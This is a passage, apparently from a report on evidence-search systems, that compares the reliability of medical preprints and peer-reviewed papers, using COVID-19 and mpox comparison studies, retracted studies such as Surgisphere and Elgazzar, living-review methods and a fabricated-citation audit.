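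A plausible guess for *u* in COVID-19 trials is between 10% and 25%, which would mean that about 3% to 7% of trial preprints have an unreliable main conclusion. The words "not peer reviewed" should add roughly that much to a reader's doubts about a new trial, beyond any doubts raised by its size and design.

A lack of peer review is a stronger warning sign in an old preprint than in a new one. Most trials posted last week will eventually reach a journal, but one that hasn't after two years probably never will. If *u*, the share of never-published preprints with unreliable conclusions, is 25%, the chance of an unreliable conclusion is about 7% for the new preprint and 25% for the old one.

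A preprint's recorded status may also be out of date. Janda and colleagues waited two years, searched by hand as well as through medRxiv's records, and found journal articles for 625 of 840 COVID-19 preprints (74%). Drzymalla and colleagues could link only 36% on bioRxiv and medRxiv. The samples differ, but missing links probably explain a good part of the gap. In Gehanno and colleagues' sample, medRxiv's pages did not mention the journal version of 53 of the 124 published preprints (43%), so a system that relied on those pages would mark these reviewed studies as unreviewed. Matching titles would not fully solve the problem, because more than a third of the published versions had a new title.

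### Why two versions might agree

A preprint and its journal article may match because the preprint was sound or because reviewers missed its faults. The authors may also have fixed problems early, in response to comments, so that the comparison began with an already corrected manuscript.

There is a serious possibility that peer review misses faults. In the COVID-NMA data, raters had judged every trial's risk of bias independently of the journals. Of the 81 pairs that agreed on every outcome, only 7 were rated low risk, and the other 74 had "some concerns" or worse. Such a rating doesn't prove that a result is wrong, and it sometimes reflects missing detail in the write-up, but it does show that a pair can agree closely even when the trial's methods are weak.

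The mpox studies show a similar pattern. Sterian and colleagues used a standard checklist to rate the preprint and journal versions of ten cross-sectional, cohort and case-control studies. Eight were at high risk of bias in both versions. The raters knew which versions had been peer reviewed and might have been expected to favour them, so the lack of improvement is more convincing. Many of these studies recruited whoever was easy to reach or failed to adjust for other differences between groups. Peer review can't improve the sample of a finished study, though reviewers can ask for better adjustment or a more cautious conclusion.

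Preprints are sometimes corrected early. Oikonomidi and colleagues found 91 preprints with more than one version, and in 35 of them the results or conclusion changed between the first version and the latest. The first preprint of a trial of the antiviral combination lopinavir/ritonavir covered 44 patients, reported side effects in 24% of those who took the drugs, and did not describe its results as preliminary. A new version three weeks later covered 86 patients and reported side effects in 35% of those who took the drugs.

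Public comment probably accounts for little of this. Of the 184 preprints that Brierley and colleagues studied, only 28 had received any comments on the server. Oikonomidi and colleagues paired preprints with articles, and 92% of those preprints had no comments on PubPeer, a site where researchers discuss papers. Most preprints also have only one version. Among Janda and colleagues' 547 pairs, 87 had a preprint with several versions, and the rates of agreement stayed much the same when the team used the first version of each.

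Some preprints have already benefited from private feedback that is hard to trace, which would make the measured effect of peer review look smaller than it is. Brierley and colleagues cite a survey in which 86% of bioRxiv authors said they had posted before receiving reviews from their first-choice journal. Some of the others had posted after answering reviewers' comments or after a rejection.

So early correction can explain only part of the agreement. Comparing texts cannot show whether a study is sound or the reviewers missed its faults, so someone has to assess the methods directly, as the COVID-NMA raters did.

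### Trials, observational studies, models and laboratory work

Knowing whether a study has been peer reviewed is least informative for large randomised trials, where the number of patients and the risk of bias are more informative. The two samples of trials contain 228 pairs of preprints and published articles, probably with some overlap, and the conclusions changed in only 2 pairs. One reason may be that investigators usually choose a trial's main outcome and analysis before they see the results, which leaves reviewers less to argue about.

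Observational studies involve more choices after the data are in, and a reviewer who questions one of those choices can change the answer. All three reversals among the mpox pairs were observational:

- A survey in Iraq's Kurdistan region first found that people knew too little about mpox. After the authors dropped a question and changed the scoring, the journal version called their knowledge sufficient.
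- Another preprint reported that 69% of respondents intended to reduce their number of sexual partners and 78% intended to have less sex. In the journal version, the figures were 31% and 22%. Each pair adds up to 100%, which looks very much like a coding mistake that somebody caught.
- A cohort study first found no link between earlier syphilis and mpox, so the authors left syphilis out of their full statistical model. In the journal version they included it and concluded that it was a risk factor.

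That is 3 of the 10 cross-sectional, cohort and case-control pairs in the mpox sample, compared with about 4% in Janda and colleagues' much larger and mostly observational sample. The larger sample is the better guide to an ordinary observational preprint. The mpox sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it reflects the conditions a search system faces in the first few months of a health emergency, when surveys are hurried and there is little else to cite. In prevention research, the five studies whose conclusions changed in substance were also observational. Four were cross-sectional and one was ecological, meaning that it compared whole populations instead of individuals.

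For models that predict the course of an epidemic, peer review seems to affect the size of the forecast more than its direction. Sterian and colleagues compared 15 modelling preprints with their journal versions. Six journal versions strengthened or softened a main conclusion, and none reversed one. One preprint predicted between 10 and 10,000 additional cases if enough infections entered a particular population, and the journal version cut the upper figure to 3,000. That difference would matter to a health department deciding how much vaccine to order, even though both versions warn of an outbreak.

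Laboratory papers appear to change little between preprint and publication. The Journalist's Resource describes a comparison of nearly 18,000 life-science preprints with their published versions, in which most differences came from typesetting and mentions of supplementary files. *Tracking claim changes from preprint to publication across 72,644 biomedical studies* (2026) used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract one main claim and two secondary claims from each version of bioRxiv papers and to classify any change as minor or major. On 550 pairs that four people also labelled, the model's agreement with them was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. According to Nature's *Think preprints are unreliable?* (2026), the researchers see their results as a sign that preprints are reliable, while some other scientists urge more caution. The claim-tracking study is by far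 the largest of its kind, but it too includes only preprints that reached a journal.

Studies of diagnostic tests deserve more suspicion than other work with a laboratory component. Journals published 6 of the 11 mpox preprints on test accuracy, compared with all 6 on experiments using cells or other material outside the body. In prevention research, 32% of diagnostic studies reached a journal within a year, compared with 71% of cross-sectional studies. A large share of the studies a doctor might use to decide which test to trust is therefore unpublished, and we can infer little about them from the good agreement between other preprints and their journal versions.

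### Where the data are missing

Models are the study type with the largest gap in the evidence. They made up a fifth of new medRxiv preprints in September 2020, but Janda and colleagues left them out of their comparison, and Oikonomidi and colleagues and Sommer and colleagues excluded simulations. Sterian and colleagues included models but found no validated tool for rating the quality of mathematical or predictive ones, so their 15 pairs show that forecasts changed but not whether they improved.

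There is even less evidence on unpublished preprints. Sterian and colleagues rated seven with the same tools they used for the published ones and saw no clear difference in quality. Five of the seven were studies of diagnostic tests, and none was a randomised trial. For a useful estimate of *u*, reviewers would need to rate a few hundred unpublished preprints mixed with published ones, without knowing which were which.

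Reviewers' reports would help show which changes came from review and which from the authors' own work, but they are rarely public. Among Brierley and colleagues' pairs, journals had released the reports for 3.4% of the COVID-19 papers and 12.4% of the others. Almost all the clinical pairs date from late 2019 to 2022, and they cover only two emergencies, COVID-19 and mpox. It is unknown whether reviewers would change more or less in early papers on a disease with far fewer patients and specialists.

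## False findings that spread from preprints and from journals

Comparisons of preprints with their journal versions miss any error that both share, including fabricated data. A few false findings about COVID-19 drew so much attention that outsiders publicly debunked them. Two of the best-known cases began with preprints and two with journal articles.

### HIV and the new coronavirus

On 31 January 2020, the day after the WHO declared the emergency, nine researchers in Delhi posted *Uncanny similarity of unique inserts in the 2019-nCoV spike protein to HIV-1* (Pradhan, Pandey and colleagues, 2020) on bioRxiv. They compared the protein that the new virus uses to enter cells with the same protein in the SARS virus. They found four short insertions and reported that each resembled part of an HIV protein. Many people online concluded that somebody had built the virus in a laboratory.

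Matches this short prove almost nothing. The shortest insertions are six amino acids long, and the 20 amino acids can form 20⁶, or 64 million, different strings of that length. If all were equally common, any given string would turn up by chance about 100 times in a database of 6.4 billion amino acids, and the public databases are larger than that.

Other scientists quickly objected, and Massive Science (2020) noted the withdrawal on 2 February. The authors replaced the file with a notice that they planned to revise the paper in response to comments on their methods and interpretation. The preprint was withdrawn after two days, but by then the story was popular on Facebook and Twitter. The fact-checking site Science Feedback lists ZeroHedge and Infowars among the websites that spread it. That April, Luc Montagnier, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV, repeated the claim, which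 Science Feedback traced to the withdrawn preprint.

### The Elgazzar trial of ivermectin

On 13 November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and five colleagues posted a study of the antiparasitic drug ivermectin on the preprint server Research Square. They described the study as a randomised trial and, according to i-Base's *Reviews of ivermectin for COVID-19*, reported a 90% benefit.

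Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, was among the first to find serious problems in a preprint claiming that ivermectin was effective against Covid-19. CodeBlue's *Huge Study Claiming Ivermectin Effective Against Covid-19 Retracted Amid Fraud, Plagiarism Concerns* (2021) describes signs of copied text and fabricated data. Lawrence set out the case himself in *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*, published by GRFTR. Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021, 243 days after posting it.

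By then other researchers had included the trial in meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials into one estimate. A single extreme trial can change that estimate a lot. Suppose that in the genuine trials of a drug, 40 of 1,000 treated patients died, compared with 42 of 1,000 untreated patients. The drug seems to cut deaths by about 5%, which could easily be chance. If a fabricated trial is added in which 2 of 200 treated patients and 20 of 200 untreated patients died, the totals become 42 deaths and 62, a reduction of 32%, although only one patient in six comes from the fabricated trial.

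One of the affected meta-analyses, by Hill and colleagues, came out in the journal *Open Forum Infectious Diseases* on 6 July 2021, eight days before the withdrawal. The site Retraction Watch (2021) reported that on 9 August the journal posted an expression of concern, which is a public warning that a paper may be unreliable. In it, the journal said Hill and colleagues would retract the article and submit a new version without the Elgazzar trial. A day later, the original article still had no link to the warning.

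A search system limited to peer-reviewed papers would have excluded Elgazzar's preprint but included Hill's article, which relied partly on it. Peer review of a meta-analysis is not peer review of the trials in it, and the article's review-status field would show only that the meta-analysis was reviewed.

Even peer-reviewed papers on ivermectin disagreed. The GRFTR article cites a June 2021 paper in *Clinical Infectious Diseases* that called the drug "not a viable option". In one trial that i-Base summarises, 14 of 250 patients on ivermectin were hospitalised, against 21 of 251 on a placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. Also, a small Lebanese trial of ivermectin published in the journal *Viruses* in 2021 was retracted later that year (Samaha, Mouawia and colleagues, 2021, *Retraction*).

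### The Gautret study of hydroxychloroquine

In March 2020, *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* (Gautret et al., 2020) reported that hydroxychloroquine cleared the coronavirus from patients' noses and throats. The Marseille team studied 36 patients. Twenty took the drug, and six of those also took azithromycin, an antibiotic. The study measured whether a swab still contained virus on the sixth day, which is little evidence of whether patients got better. The untreated group included patients at another hospital and patients who had refused the drug. The analysis also left out six other treated patients, one of whom had died and three of whom had gone to intensive care.

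The *International Journal of Antimicrobial Agents* received the manuscript on 16 March and accepted it on 17 March, according to *COVID-19 Research*, a review of hurried pandemic science. The article was online by 20 March. The later retraction notice gives 20 March as the submission date, which would make the peer review even faster. One of the authors later said that recruitment began on 6 March, and according to the abstract, patients joined until 16 March. Anyone who joined after about 10 March could not have had a sixth-day result by the 16th.

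*COVID-19 therapeutics* (Singh and Ravinetto, 2020) describes how governments acted within days. The French team announced its hydroxychloroquine results on 16 March, and by 19 March President Trump was calling the drug a "game changer". France allowed hospitals to use it for serious cases, Italy agreed to pay for it, and on 28 March the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised emergency use for some hospital patients. People who took hydroxychloroquine for lupus or rheumatoid arthritis faced shortages. By the time the FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, the federal government had distributed 31 million tablets and had another 63 million in store. The Marseille study was not the only cause, since Chinese scientists had reported good results with chloroquine in February, but it was the one in the news.

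The first official doubts also came quickly, on 3 April, when ISAC, the society that co-owns the journal, stated that the article did not meet its expected standard. But ISAC's *Gautret et al investigation* (2020) also maintains that the peer review followed the rules. An associate editor had handled the manuscript because the journal's editor-in-chief was a co-author. An outside reviewer's critique followed in July, but the journal left the article in place.

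The publisher retracted the paper on 17 December 2024, almost four years and nine months after publication (Fortune, 2024). According to the notice, which entered the record on 26 December, the journal could not confirm whether all the patients had joined the study after ethical approval, or whether they should have given consent to receive azithromycin. Three authors had asked to have their names removed, one of them because she believed that the laboratories in Nice and Marseille had interpreted their virus tests differently. Five others, including Gautret, disputed the retraction.

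Until that December, a search tool that checked every source for retraction would have found nothing wrong with this one.

### Surgisphere and the Solidarity trial

Surgisphere, the company behind the hospital records in the retracted *Lancet* paper, had already supplied data for *Cardiovascular Disease, Drug Therapy, and Mortality in Covid-19* (2020), which the *New England Journal of Medicine* put online on 1 May. Some doctors feared that two common kinds of blood-pressure drug, ACE inhibitors and ARBs, made COVID-19 worse. Mehra, Desai and colleagues used records supposedly from 169 hospitals and found no link between the drugs and deaths in hospital, as Brief19's *Research Briefing* (2020) summarised.

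The *Lancet* paper claimed to cover 671 hospitals and linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to more deaths and more disturbances of heart rhythm. It had an immediate effect on Solidarity, the WHO's international randomised trial of COVID-19 treatments, which had enrolled nearly 3,500 patients in 17 countries:

- **22 May 2020:** The *Lancet* published the paper. The British drug regulator contacted the RECOVERY investigators about their own hydroxychloroquine patients.
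- **23 May:** Solidarity's executive group paused enrolment in the hydroxychloroquine arm, the group of patients assigned to the drug.
- **24 May:** RECOVERY's monitoring committee, having urgently reviewed the trial's own data, saw no reason to stop recruiting.
- **28 May:** 120 researchers signed a letter to the *Lancet* questioning the data and the analysis.
- **2 June:** The *Lancet* issued an expression of concern.
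- **3 June:** The WHO announced that the hydroxychloroquine arm would resume.
- **4 June:** The authors retracted the *New England Journal* article.
- **5 June:** The *Lancet*'s retraction notice appeared.

The WHO's scientists knew the evidence was weak when they paused hydroxychloroquine enrolment. In Rev's transcript *World Health Organization (WHO) Coronavirus Press Conference May 25* (2020), chief scientist Soumya Swaminathan warned that observational studies can be biased however large they are. She said the group had decided to "err on the side of caution" while the trial's safety board looked at the data. The board found no reason to change the trial, according to Rev's *World Health Organization (WHO) Coronavirus Press Conference June 3* (2020), and the pause ended after 11 days. RECOVERY avoided a pause by checking its own randomised patients first, which was the better response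 to an alarming observational study in any journal. France, Italy and Australia also stopped enrolling patients in hydroxychloroquine trials, withdrew permission to use the drug for COVID-19, or did both.

Early critics mostly attacked the statistics. In Health Policy Watch's *WHO Pauses Hydroxychloroquine Arm Of COVID-19 Clinical Trial*, the malaria researcher James Watson argued that the analysis had not properly adjusted for how ill the patients were. The larger problem was the records. In *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote that they could no longer vouch for the records. In *Retraction*, the notice for the earlier article, Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) wrote that not all of them had had access to the raw data.

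A retraction does not make the opposite conclusion true. Later randomised trials also found that continuing the blood-pressure drugs was safe. Solidarity ended its hydroxychloroquine arm for good on 17 June because large randomised trials had by then found that the drug did not reduce deaths (PAHO, 2020).

### What each weighting would have answered

The table shows how two simple hypothetical systems would handle these cases. The "newest first" system searches preprints and journals and answers from the latest relevant study. The "reviewed only" system searches only journal articles. Both are generously assumed to add new papers at once and drop them on the day of a retraction or withdrawal.

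| Release and question | Newest first, in the first week | Reviewed only, in the first week | When each would have corrected itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV preprint, 31 January 2020: does the new virus contain parts of HIV? | Apparently yes, until the withdrawal | No study of the question | Newest first: 2 February 2020. Reviewed only: no error to correct |
| Gautret, 20 March 2020: does hydroxychloroquine help? | Yes | Yes | Newest first: within weeks, as other studies appeared. Reviewed only: 8 October 2020 if it preferred the RECOVERY article, otherwise as late as 17 December 2024 |
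| Surgisphere in the *New England Journal*, 1 May 2020: do ACE inhibitors or ARBs raise the risk of death? | No | No | Both would have lost the source by 4 June 2020, though the answer held up |
| Surgisphere in the *Lancet*, 22 May 2020: is hydroxychloroquine dangerous for COVID-19 patients? | Yes, more of them die | Yes, more of them die | Both: by 5 June 2020, or 2 June if they heeded the expression of concern |
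| Elgazzar, 13 November 2020: does ivermectin help? | Yes, a great deal | Too little evidence to say | Newest first: when a newer study displaced it, or 14 July 2021 at the latest. Reviewed only: misled through Hill's article by 6 July 2021, with a warning on 9 August |

Excluding preprints would have prevented the first error and delayed the last. It would not have prevented or delayed the Gautret and Surgisphere errors, and it could have prolonged the Gautret error by years.

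The newest-first system soon moves a false finding down the list, but only because newer papers appear, not because it detects the error. In the first ten months of 2020, medRxiv and bioRxiv together received about 34 COVID-19 preprints a day, so almost any paper on a popular question soon had a newer one above it. The same rule would have pushed down sound findings, ranking the RECOVERY result on dexamethasone below papers posted the following week.

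The delays also had different causes. The problems in the Elgazzar preprint went unnoticed for a long time, although the server acted soon after the accusations became public. Critics raised concerns about the Gautret paper promptly, but the publisher was slow to respond. Checking for retractions every day would not shorten either delay. A system could have detected the Gautret problem in April 2020 from the society's statement, but a statement on a society's website is not a retraction notice and may not be in the corpus.

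### Fabricated references in reviewed papers

A newer problem with peer review is that more published papers now cite studies that do not exist. Language models can generate a fake reference with a plausible title and authors and the name of a real journal. If neither the paper's authors nor its reviewers look it up, the reference is published.

In May 2026 the *Lancet* published *Fabricated citations*, a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. They checked some 97 million references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones, in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the team used AI to separate invented references from real ones with formatting errors. HealthDay quotes Topaz as saying that 18 of the 30 references in one paper were fake.

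News reports give the increase in two ways that are easy to confuse:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | The same, per 10,000 papers | Reported "fabrication rate" per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | About 4 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

The last two columns give different figures for 2026, so they cannot both be counts of affected papers. The figures are consistent if 56.9 is the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That would mean about 1.6 fabricated references per affected paper, close to the average of 1.4 over the whole audit. Reading 56.9 as the number of affected papers would then overstate that number by more than half.

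The rate of fake references in published biomedical papers has risen steeply. According to the letter, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected, so a system that relied on correction notices would miss nearly all of them. Review articles had a higher rate than other papers, 16.7 per 10,000 against 10.6, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. This is a problem for search tools that give reviews extra weight, and for doctors who rely on reviews because they have no time to read the original studies. Topaz warned that other papers were already citing some of the fake references. AI tools can also repeat them.

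The audit did not establish a cause, but it mentions careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts, as possible ones. Practical Neurology notes that the audit could examine only open-access papers and references with PubMed identifiers, and that it did not estimate how many fabricated references its method missed. The true rate is probably higher.

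A fake reference does not make a paper's results false, and more than 99.6% of the papers from early 2026 had none that the audit could detect. But a fake reference does suggest that nobody checked that part of the paper, even though looking up a reference takes only a minute or two. The reported figures are therefore a reason to trust the label "peer reviewed" somewhat less. They don't show whether journals or preprints are worse, because they include no comparable rate for preprints.

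### Why famous cases do not give an error rate

The Surgisphere papers and the Elgazzar preprint became famous because their claims mattered and someone found the problems. A false paper on a dull question may never get the scrutiny that Jack Lawrence gave the Elgazzar preprint. These cases are therefore good evidence of how errors get through, but they can't reliably show how often that happens.

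Retraction counts miss papers that are retracted later. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* reports that Retraction Watch listed 33 retracted COVID-19 papers on 24 September 2020. By the end of October there were more than 125,000 publications on COVID-19, so about one in 3,800 had been retracted. The Gautret study was not on the list because it was not retracted until four years later. The list also included honest mistakes. One research team retracted its study on whether masks block the virus after eight weeks because it had misunderstood the limit of what its laboratory test could detect.

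The number of retractions depends on how many papers are wrong and on how likely someone is to catch each one and get a notice issued:

*retractions per 10,000 papers = wrong papers per 10,000 × chance that a wrong paper gets a notice*

Suppose 300 of every 10,000 preprints are wrong and 1% of those get a notice, while 100 of every 10,000 journal articles are wrong and 5% of those get one. The preprints would have 3 notices and the journal articles 5, so journals would look worse by notice count even though their articles were wrong a third as often. Under different assumptions, preprints could look worse even though they were wrong less often.

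A fair comparison of preprints and journals would need a random sample of papers from each, with the same checks on every paper's underlying data. This work is slow, and it fails whenever the data's owner refuses access, as Surgisphere did.

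## How living reviews and guideline panels use preprints

In 2020, the people who compile evidence for treatment guidelines had to decide what to do with preprints. A systematic review uses a method fixed in advance to gather every study on a question, and a living systematic review is updated as new studies appear. COVID-NMA, the living review whose data Davidson and colleagues used to compare preprints with journal articles, included preprints and rated them by the same rules as journal articles. It then tested how much each answer depended on them. Software could follow much of this procedure.

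### The COVID-NMA procedure

COVID-NMA covered randomised trials of COVID-19 treatments and preventive measures, and its team updated the results every week. Oikonomidi and colleagues report that in 2020 two reviewers independently searched medRxiv and PubMed every day. Later the team relied mainly on searches already compiled by the L·OVE platform, which draws on databases, trial registries and preprint servers, and by the Cochrane COVID-19 Study Register.

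*Interleukin-6 blocking agents for treating COVID-19* (Ghosn, Assi and colleagues, 2023) reviews trials of one group of anti-inflammatory drugs. By June 2022, its search had produced 49,770 references, which the reviewers narrowed to 32 trials. Nine of the 32 had no journal article, so a search tool limited to journals would have missed them. Two of the nine were preprints, two had posted results only in a registry, and five were unpublished trials whose results came from a WHO working group.

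Pairs of reviewers read each report separately and entered the numbers of patients and events in an online form, which flagged any disagreement. They calculated the effects from these counts themselves, usually dividing by everyone randomised, so they didn't have to accept the trial authors' analysis. When information was missing, they asked the trial teams for it in emails sent by the WHO. They did this for 31 trials. Eight teams replied, and three of those supplied more information.

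The reviewers then judged each trial with RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for rating the risk of bias in randomised trials. It has questions in five areas:

- how the investigators randomised patients
- departures from the assigned treatment
- missing outcome data
- how the investigators measured the outcome
- whether they chose which result to report after seeing several

An algorithm turns the answers into "low", "some concerns" or "high", and the worst area sets the overall rating. None of the areas concerns peer review, but the rating is a standardised version of part of a peer reviewer's job. Davidson (2024), a thesis based on COVID-NMA, reports that in most trials systematic reviewers found problems the authors could easily have resolved, and proposes sending these findings to the authors.

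The team also had to link the different versions of each study, since treating a preprint and its journal article as two trials would count the same patients twice. Oikonomidi and colleagues matched authors, titles, treatments and trial registration numbers, and also built an algorithm that compares bibliographic records. It found 738 of 740 pairs that medRxiv had already linked. That test probably overstates the algorithm's performance, because medRxiv misses many links and may have found the easier ones. However, replies to the team's emails about unpublished preprints revealed no missed articles.

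The linking tool alerted the team when a preprint changed or reached a journal. Two reviewers compared the new report with the stored data, added anything the first version lacked and reran the analysis if necessary. They also checked Retraction Watch's database and removed retracted trials. Finally, they ran sensitivity analyses, repeating the pooled analysis once without the trials available only as preprints and once without the trials at high risk of bias.

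### One estimate with and without a preprint

One example is tocilizumab, an arthritis drug that blocks the inflammatory signal interleukin-6. The RECOVERY investigators posted their tocilizumab preprint on 11 February 2021, and COVID-NMA had added it by 13 February. The South African National Department of Health's *Tocilizumab for the treatment of COVID-19* (2021) reproduces the resulting estimate. Across eight trials and 6,363 patients, the risk ratio for death was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.97), or about 11% fewer deaths with the drug.

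A smaller version with the three largest trials is easy to work by hand. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published two of them, REMAP-CAP and COVACTA, on 25 February, while RECOVERY was still a preprint. Each trial's weight is 1 divided by the variance of the logarithm of its risk ratio:

*variance = 1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂*

Here *a* and *c* are the deaths with and without the drug, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the two groups. The pooled result is the weighted average of the logarithms, converted back to a ratio. The COVACTA deaths in the table come from the percentages in the South African review, and the REMAP-CAP deaths are those in hospital rather than within 28 days.

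| Trial | Deaths with tocilizumab | Deaths without | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY (preprint) | 596 of 2,022 | 694 of 2,094 | 0.89 (0.81 to 0.97) | 81% |
| REMAP-CAP | 98 of 350 | 142 of 397 | 0.78 (0.63 to 0.97) | 15% |
| COVACTA | 58 of 294 | 28 of 144 | 1.01 (0.68 to 1.52) | 4% |
| **All three** | | | **0.88 (0.81 to 0.95)** | |
| **Without the preprint** | | | **0.83 (0.69 to 1.00)** | |

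Dropping the preprint makes the drug look slightly better but the estimate much less precise. If 291 of every 1,000 patients would die without tocilizumab, as COVID-NMA assumed, the three trials imply 36 fewer deaths per 1,000 (range 14 to 56 fewer). The two journal articles alone imply 50 fewer (range 91 fewer to no difference). COVID-NMA's own method allows the drug's true effect to vary between trials. A common version of that method leaves the three-trial result unchanged but widens the two-trial interval to between 0.67 and 1.05.

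A doctor relying only on journals would therefore have had the right answer but much less evidence for it. It is worrying when the benefit instead depends on the preprint, as it did on the fabricated trial in the invented ivermectin example. A sensitivity analysis can't establish whether the preprint is right, but it shows reviewers which trial to examine more closely.

### Whether GRADE penalises unreviewed trials

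A lack of peer review does not by itself lower a certainty rating. COVID-NMA rated the eight-trial estimate for deaths as high certainty while RECOVERY, which supplied most of the patients, was a preprint. The team considered lowering the rating for risk of bias but decided against it because the trials with concerns contributed less than 20% of the weight. If preprint status alone counted against an estimate, the team would surely have lowered this one by a level because of RECOVERY.

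The team did lower its ratings for other tocilizumab outcomes:

- **Risk of bias:** The evidence on clinical improvement dropped one level, to moderate, because of departures from the assigned treatment and doubts about how investigators measured improvement.
- **Imprecision:** The evidence on deaths at 60 days or later dropped two levels, to low. It covered only 519 patients, and the interval ran from 0.53 to 1.40.
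- **Inconsistency:** Side effects varied between trials far more than chance would explain. This cost one level, and bias and imprecision cost one each, which left the evidence at very low.

None of the ratings were lowered for indirectness, but a later panel might have had grounds to lower them. The 32 trials in the 2023 review all ran between February 2020 and June 2021, before the Omicron variant, and the few that reported vaccination status included no fully vaccinated patients. Anyone advising on vaccinated patients in 2022 would have had to ask whether the results still applied, even those from trials published in the best journals.

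Peer review can affect a trial's risk-of-bias rating indirectly. If a preprint doesn't explain how the investigators concealed the next patient's assignment, review teams using RoB 2 may rate the trial "some concerns" until a fuller report appears. The rating is worse because information is missing, so a journal article with the same gap should not get a better one.

Two teams can apply GRADE to the same trials and still disagree. Tleyjeh, Kashour and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy and safety of tocilizumab in COVID-19 patients*, pooled the same eight trials as COVID-NMA, also with RECOVERY as a preprint. Their risk ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.78 to 1.07), and they concluded with moderate certainty that the drug had no significant effect on deaths. They counted 52 fewer patients and found more variation between the trials, which widened the interval. They also rated all eight trials at low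 risk of bias, whereas COVID-NMA had some concerns. Both teams included the preprint, and that decision mattered less here than their statistical choices.

### What guideline panels did

Guideline panels also acted on tocilizumab preprints. The South African review records three decisions from early 2021:

- **3 February:** The NIH panel in the United States had considered REMAP-CAP, then still a preprint. For patients who had just entered intensive care and needed substantial breathing support, it found too little evidence to recommend for or against the drug.
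- **18 February:** A week after the RECOVERY preprint, the Australian taskforce gave a conditional recommendation to consider tocilizumab for adults who needed oxygen.
- **5 March:** The South African panel accepted that the drug reduced deaths but suggested not using it, because treatment cost about 9,000 rand per patient and supplies were uncertain.

The South African panel rated the evidence that tocilizumab reduces deaths as high certainty, and said it would reconsider its recommendation against the drug if the price fell. A search tool that retrieved only the recommendation might lead a doctor to conclude that tocilizumab doesn't work.

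The South African panel listed the REMAP-CAP and RECOVERY preprints as the reason for its March update. It judged the unreviewed trials' risk of bias by their methods. It rated a placebo-controlled trial "low", RECOVERY "moderate" because doctors and patients knew who had received the drug, and a 65-patient Chinese trial "high", partly because of doubts about how it assigned patients.

The March table in the South African National Department of Health's *Rapid review of Tocilizumab for COVID 19* (2021) still marked REMAP-CAP and COVACTA as not peer reviewed, although the review's reference list included their journal articles from 25 February. This did no harm, because the panel did not base its ratings on these labels. A search system that weighted review status heavily would have wrongly ranked both trials lower. The panel revised the review again in May, after a journal published the RECOVERY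 result.

The WHO took a similar approach in its living guideline on COVID-19 drugs, which it revised as evidence arrived. One of the linked reviews, *Use of tocilizumab and sarilumab alone or in combination with corticosteroids*, included both preprints and peer-reviewed reports. The review matched preprints with peer-reviewed reports of the same trial by registration number, author and other trial details, and two reviewers independently extracted the data from each trial.

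### Which databases include preprints

A search tool can copy these methods only if its corpus includes preprints. PubMed, which many medical tools search, began adding some in June 2020. According to the National Library of Medicine's *NIH Preprint Pilot*, the first phase added more than 3,300 preprints on COVID-19 research supported by the NIH. Funk, Zayas-Cabán and Beck (2022), in *Phase 1 of the National Institutes of Health Preprint Pilot*, describe the aim as helping people find this research sooner without compromising users' trust.

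The policy broadened on 30 January 2023, and PubMed now takes preprints on any subject if they acknowledge direct NIH support or have an NIH-affiliated author. They must have been posted on bioRxiv, medRxiv, arXiv or Research Square on or after 1 January 2023. PubMed held over 30,000 preprints by October 2024, according to *Incorporating Preprints in Systematic Reviews* (Tong, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Each preprint's record carries a notice that the paper has not been peer reviewed, and search results mark it as a preprint.

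Builders can therefore no longer treat a PubMed record as proof of peer review. They also can't rely on PubMed to supply the important preprints in an outbreak, because the rule covers only work with NIH funding or an NIH author. It excludes the British RECOVERY trial, for example, which had neither. Even an eligible preprint can take two weeks to appear.

The COVID-19 collections differed in the same way. L·OVE included preprints regardless of who funded the research. LitCovid, the National Library of Medicine's COVID-19 collection, drew on PubMed and so lacked any preprints that PubMed did not include. Two tools described as searching "the COVID-19 literature" could therefore have very different chances of finding a new trial, depending on which collection they used.

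### Staff, speed and fraud

Cochrane's *The COVID NMA project* calls the living review process "extremely resource-demanding", and the 2023 review of interleukin-6 drugs alone had 29 authors. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* explains that limited resources led the COVID-NMA team to narrow its checks on trial reporting to drug trials. The team had fully or partly automated the screening of references, the uploading of new studies and the statistics, but extracting data and judging the risk of bias in observational studies remained slow. A language model would have to do those two jobs well to reproduce the procedure, and a system that only reorders search results does neither.

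The reviews also missed the first weeks of the pandemic. When the South African reviewers searched COVID-NMA for tocilizumab on 11 April 2020, ten weeks after the WHO declared the emergency, they found nothing. Another living review, on infections without symptoms, had its protocol ready on 1 April and its first results on 29 April. According to *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, the review's first three versions were preprints, and the first peer-reviewed version followed on 22 September. A tool that excluded preprints would have missed the review for almost five months, along with many of the studies such a review might assess.

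Careful rating also does not reliably catch fraud. RoB 2 relies largely on the investigators' account of what they did, and anyone who invents a trial can also invent a sound method of randomisation. COVID-NMA checks for retractions, but Elgazzar's trial got into ivermectin meta-analyses, and the check would remove a trial like that only after somebody else had exposed it and the journal or server had acted.

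## How search tools select and rank sources by date and review status

The COVID-NMA reviewers read each trial report before deciding how far to trust it. A literature-search AI has to pick a few sources out of millions in seconds, so it relies mostly on metadata such as the date, journal and study type.

### What each tool can search

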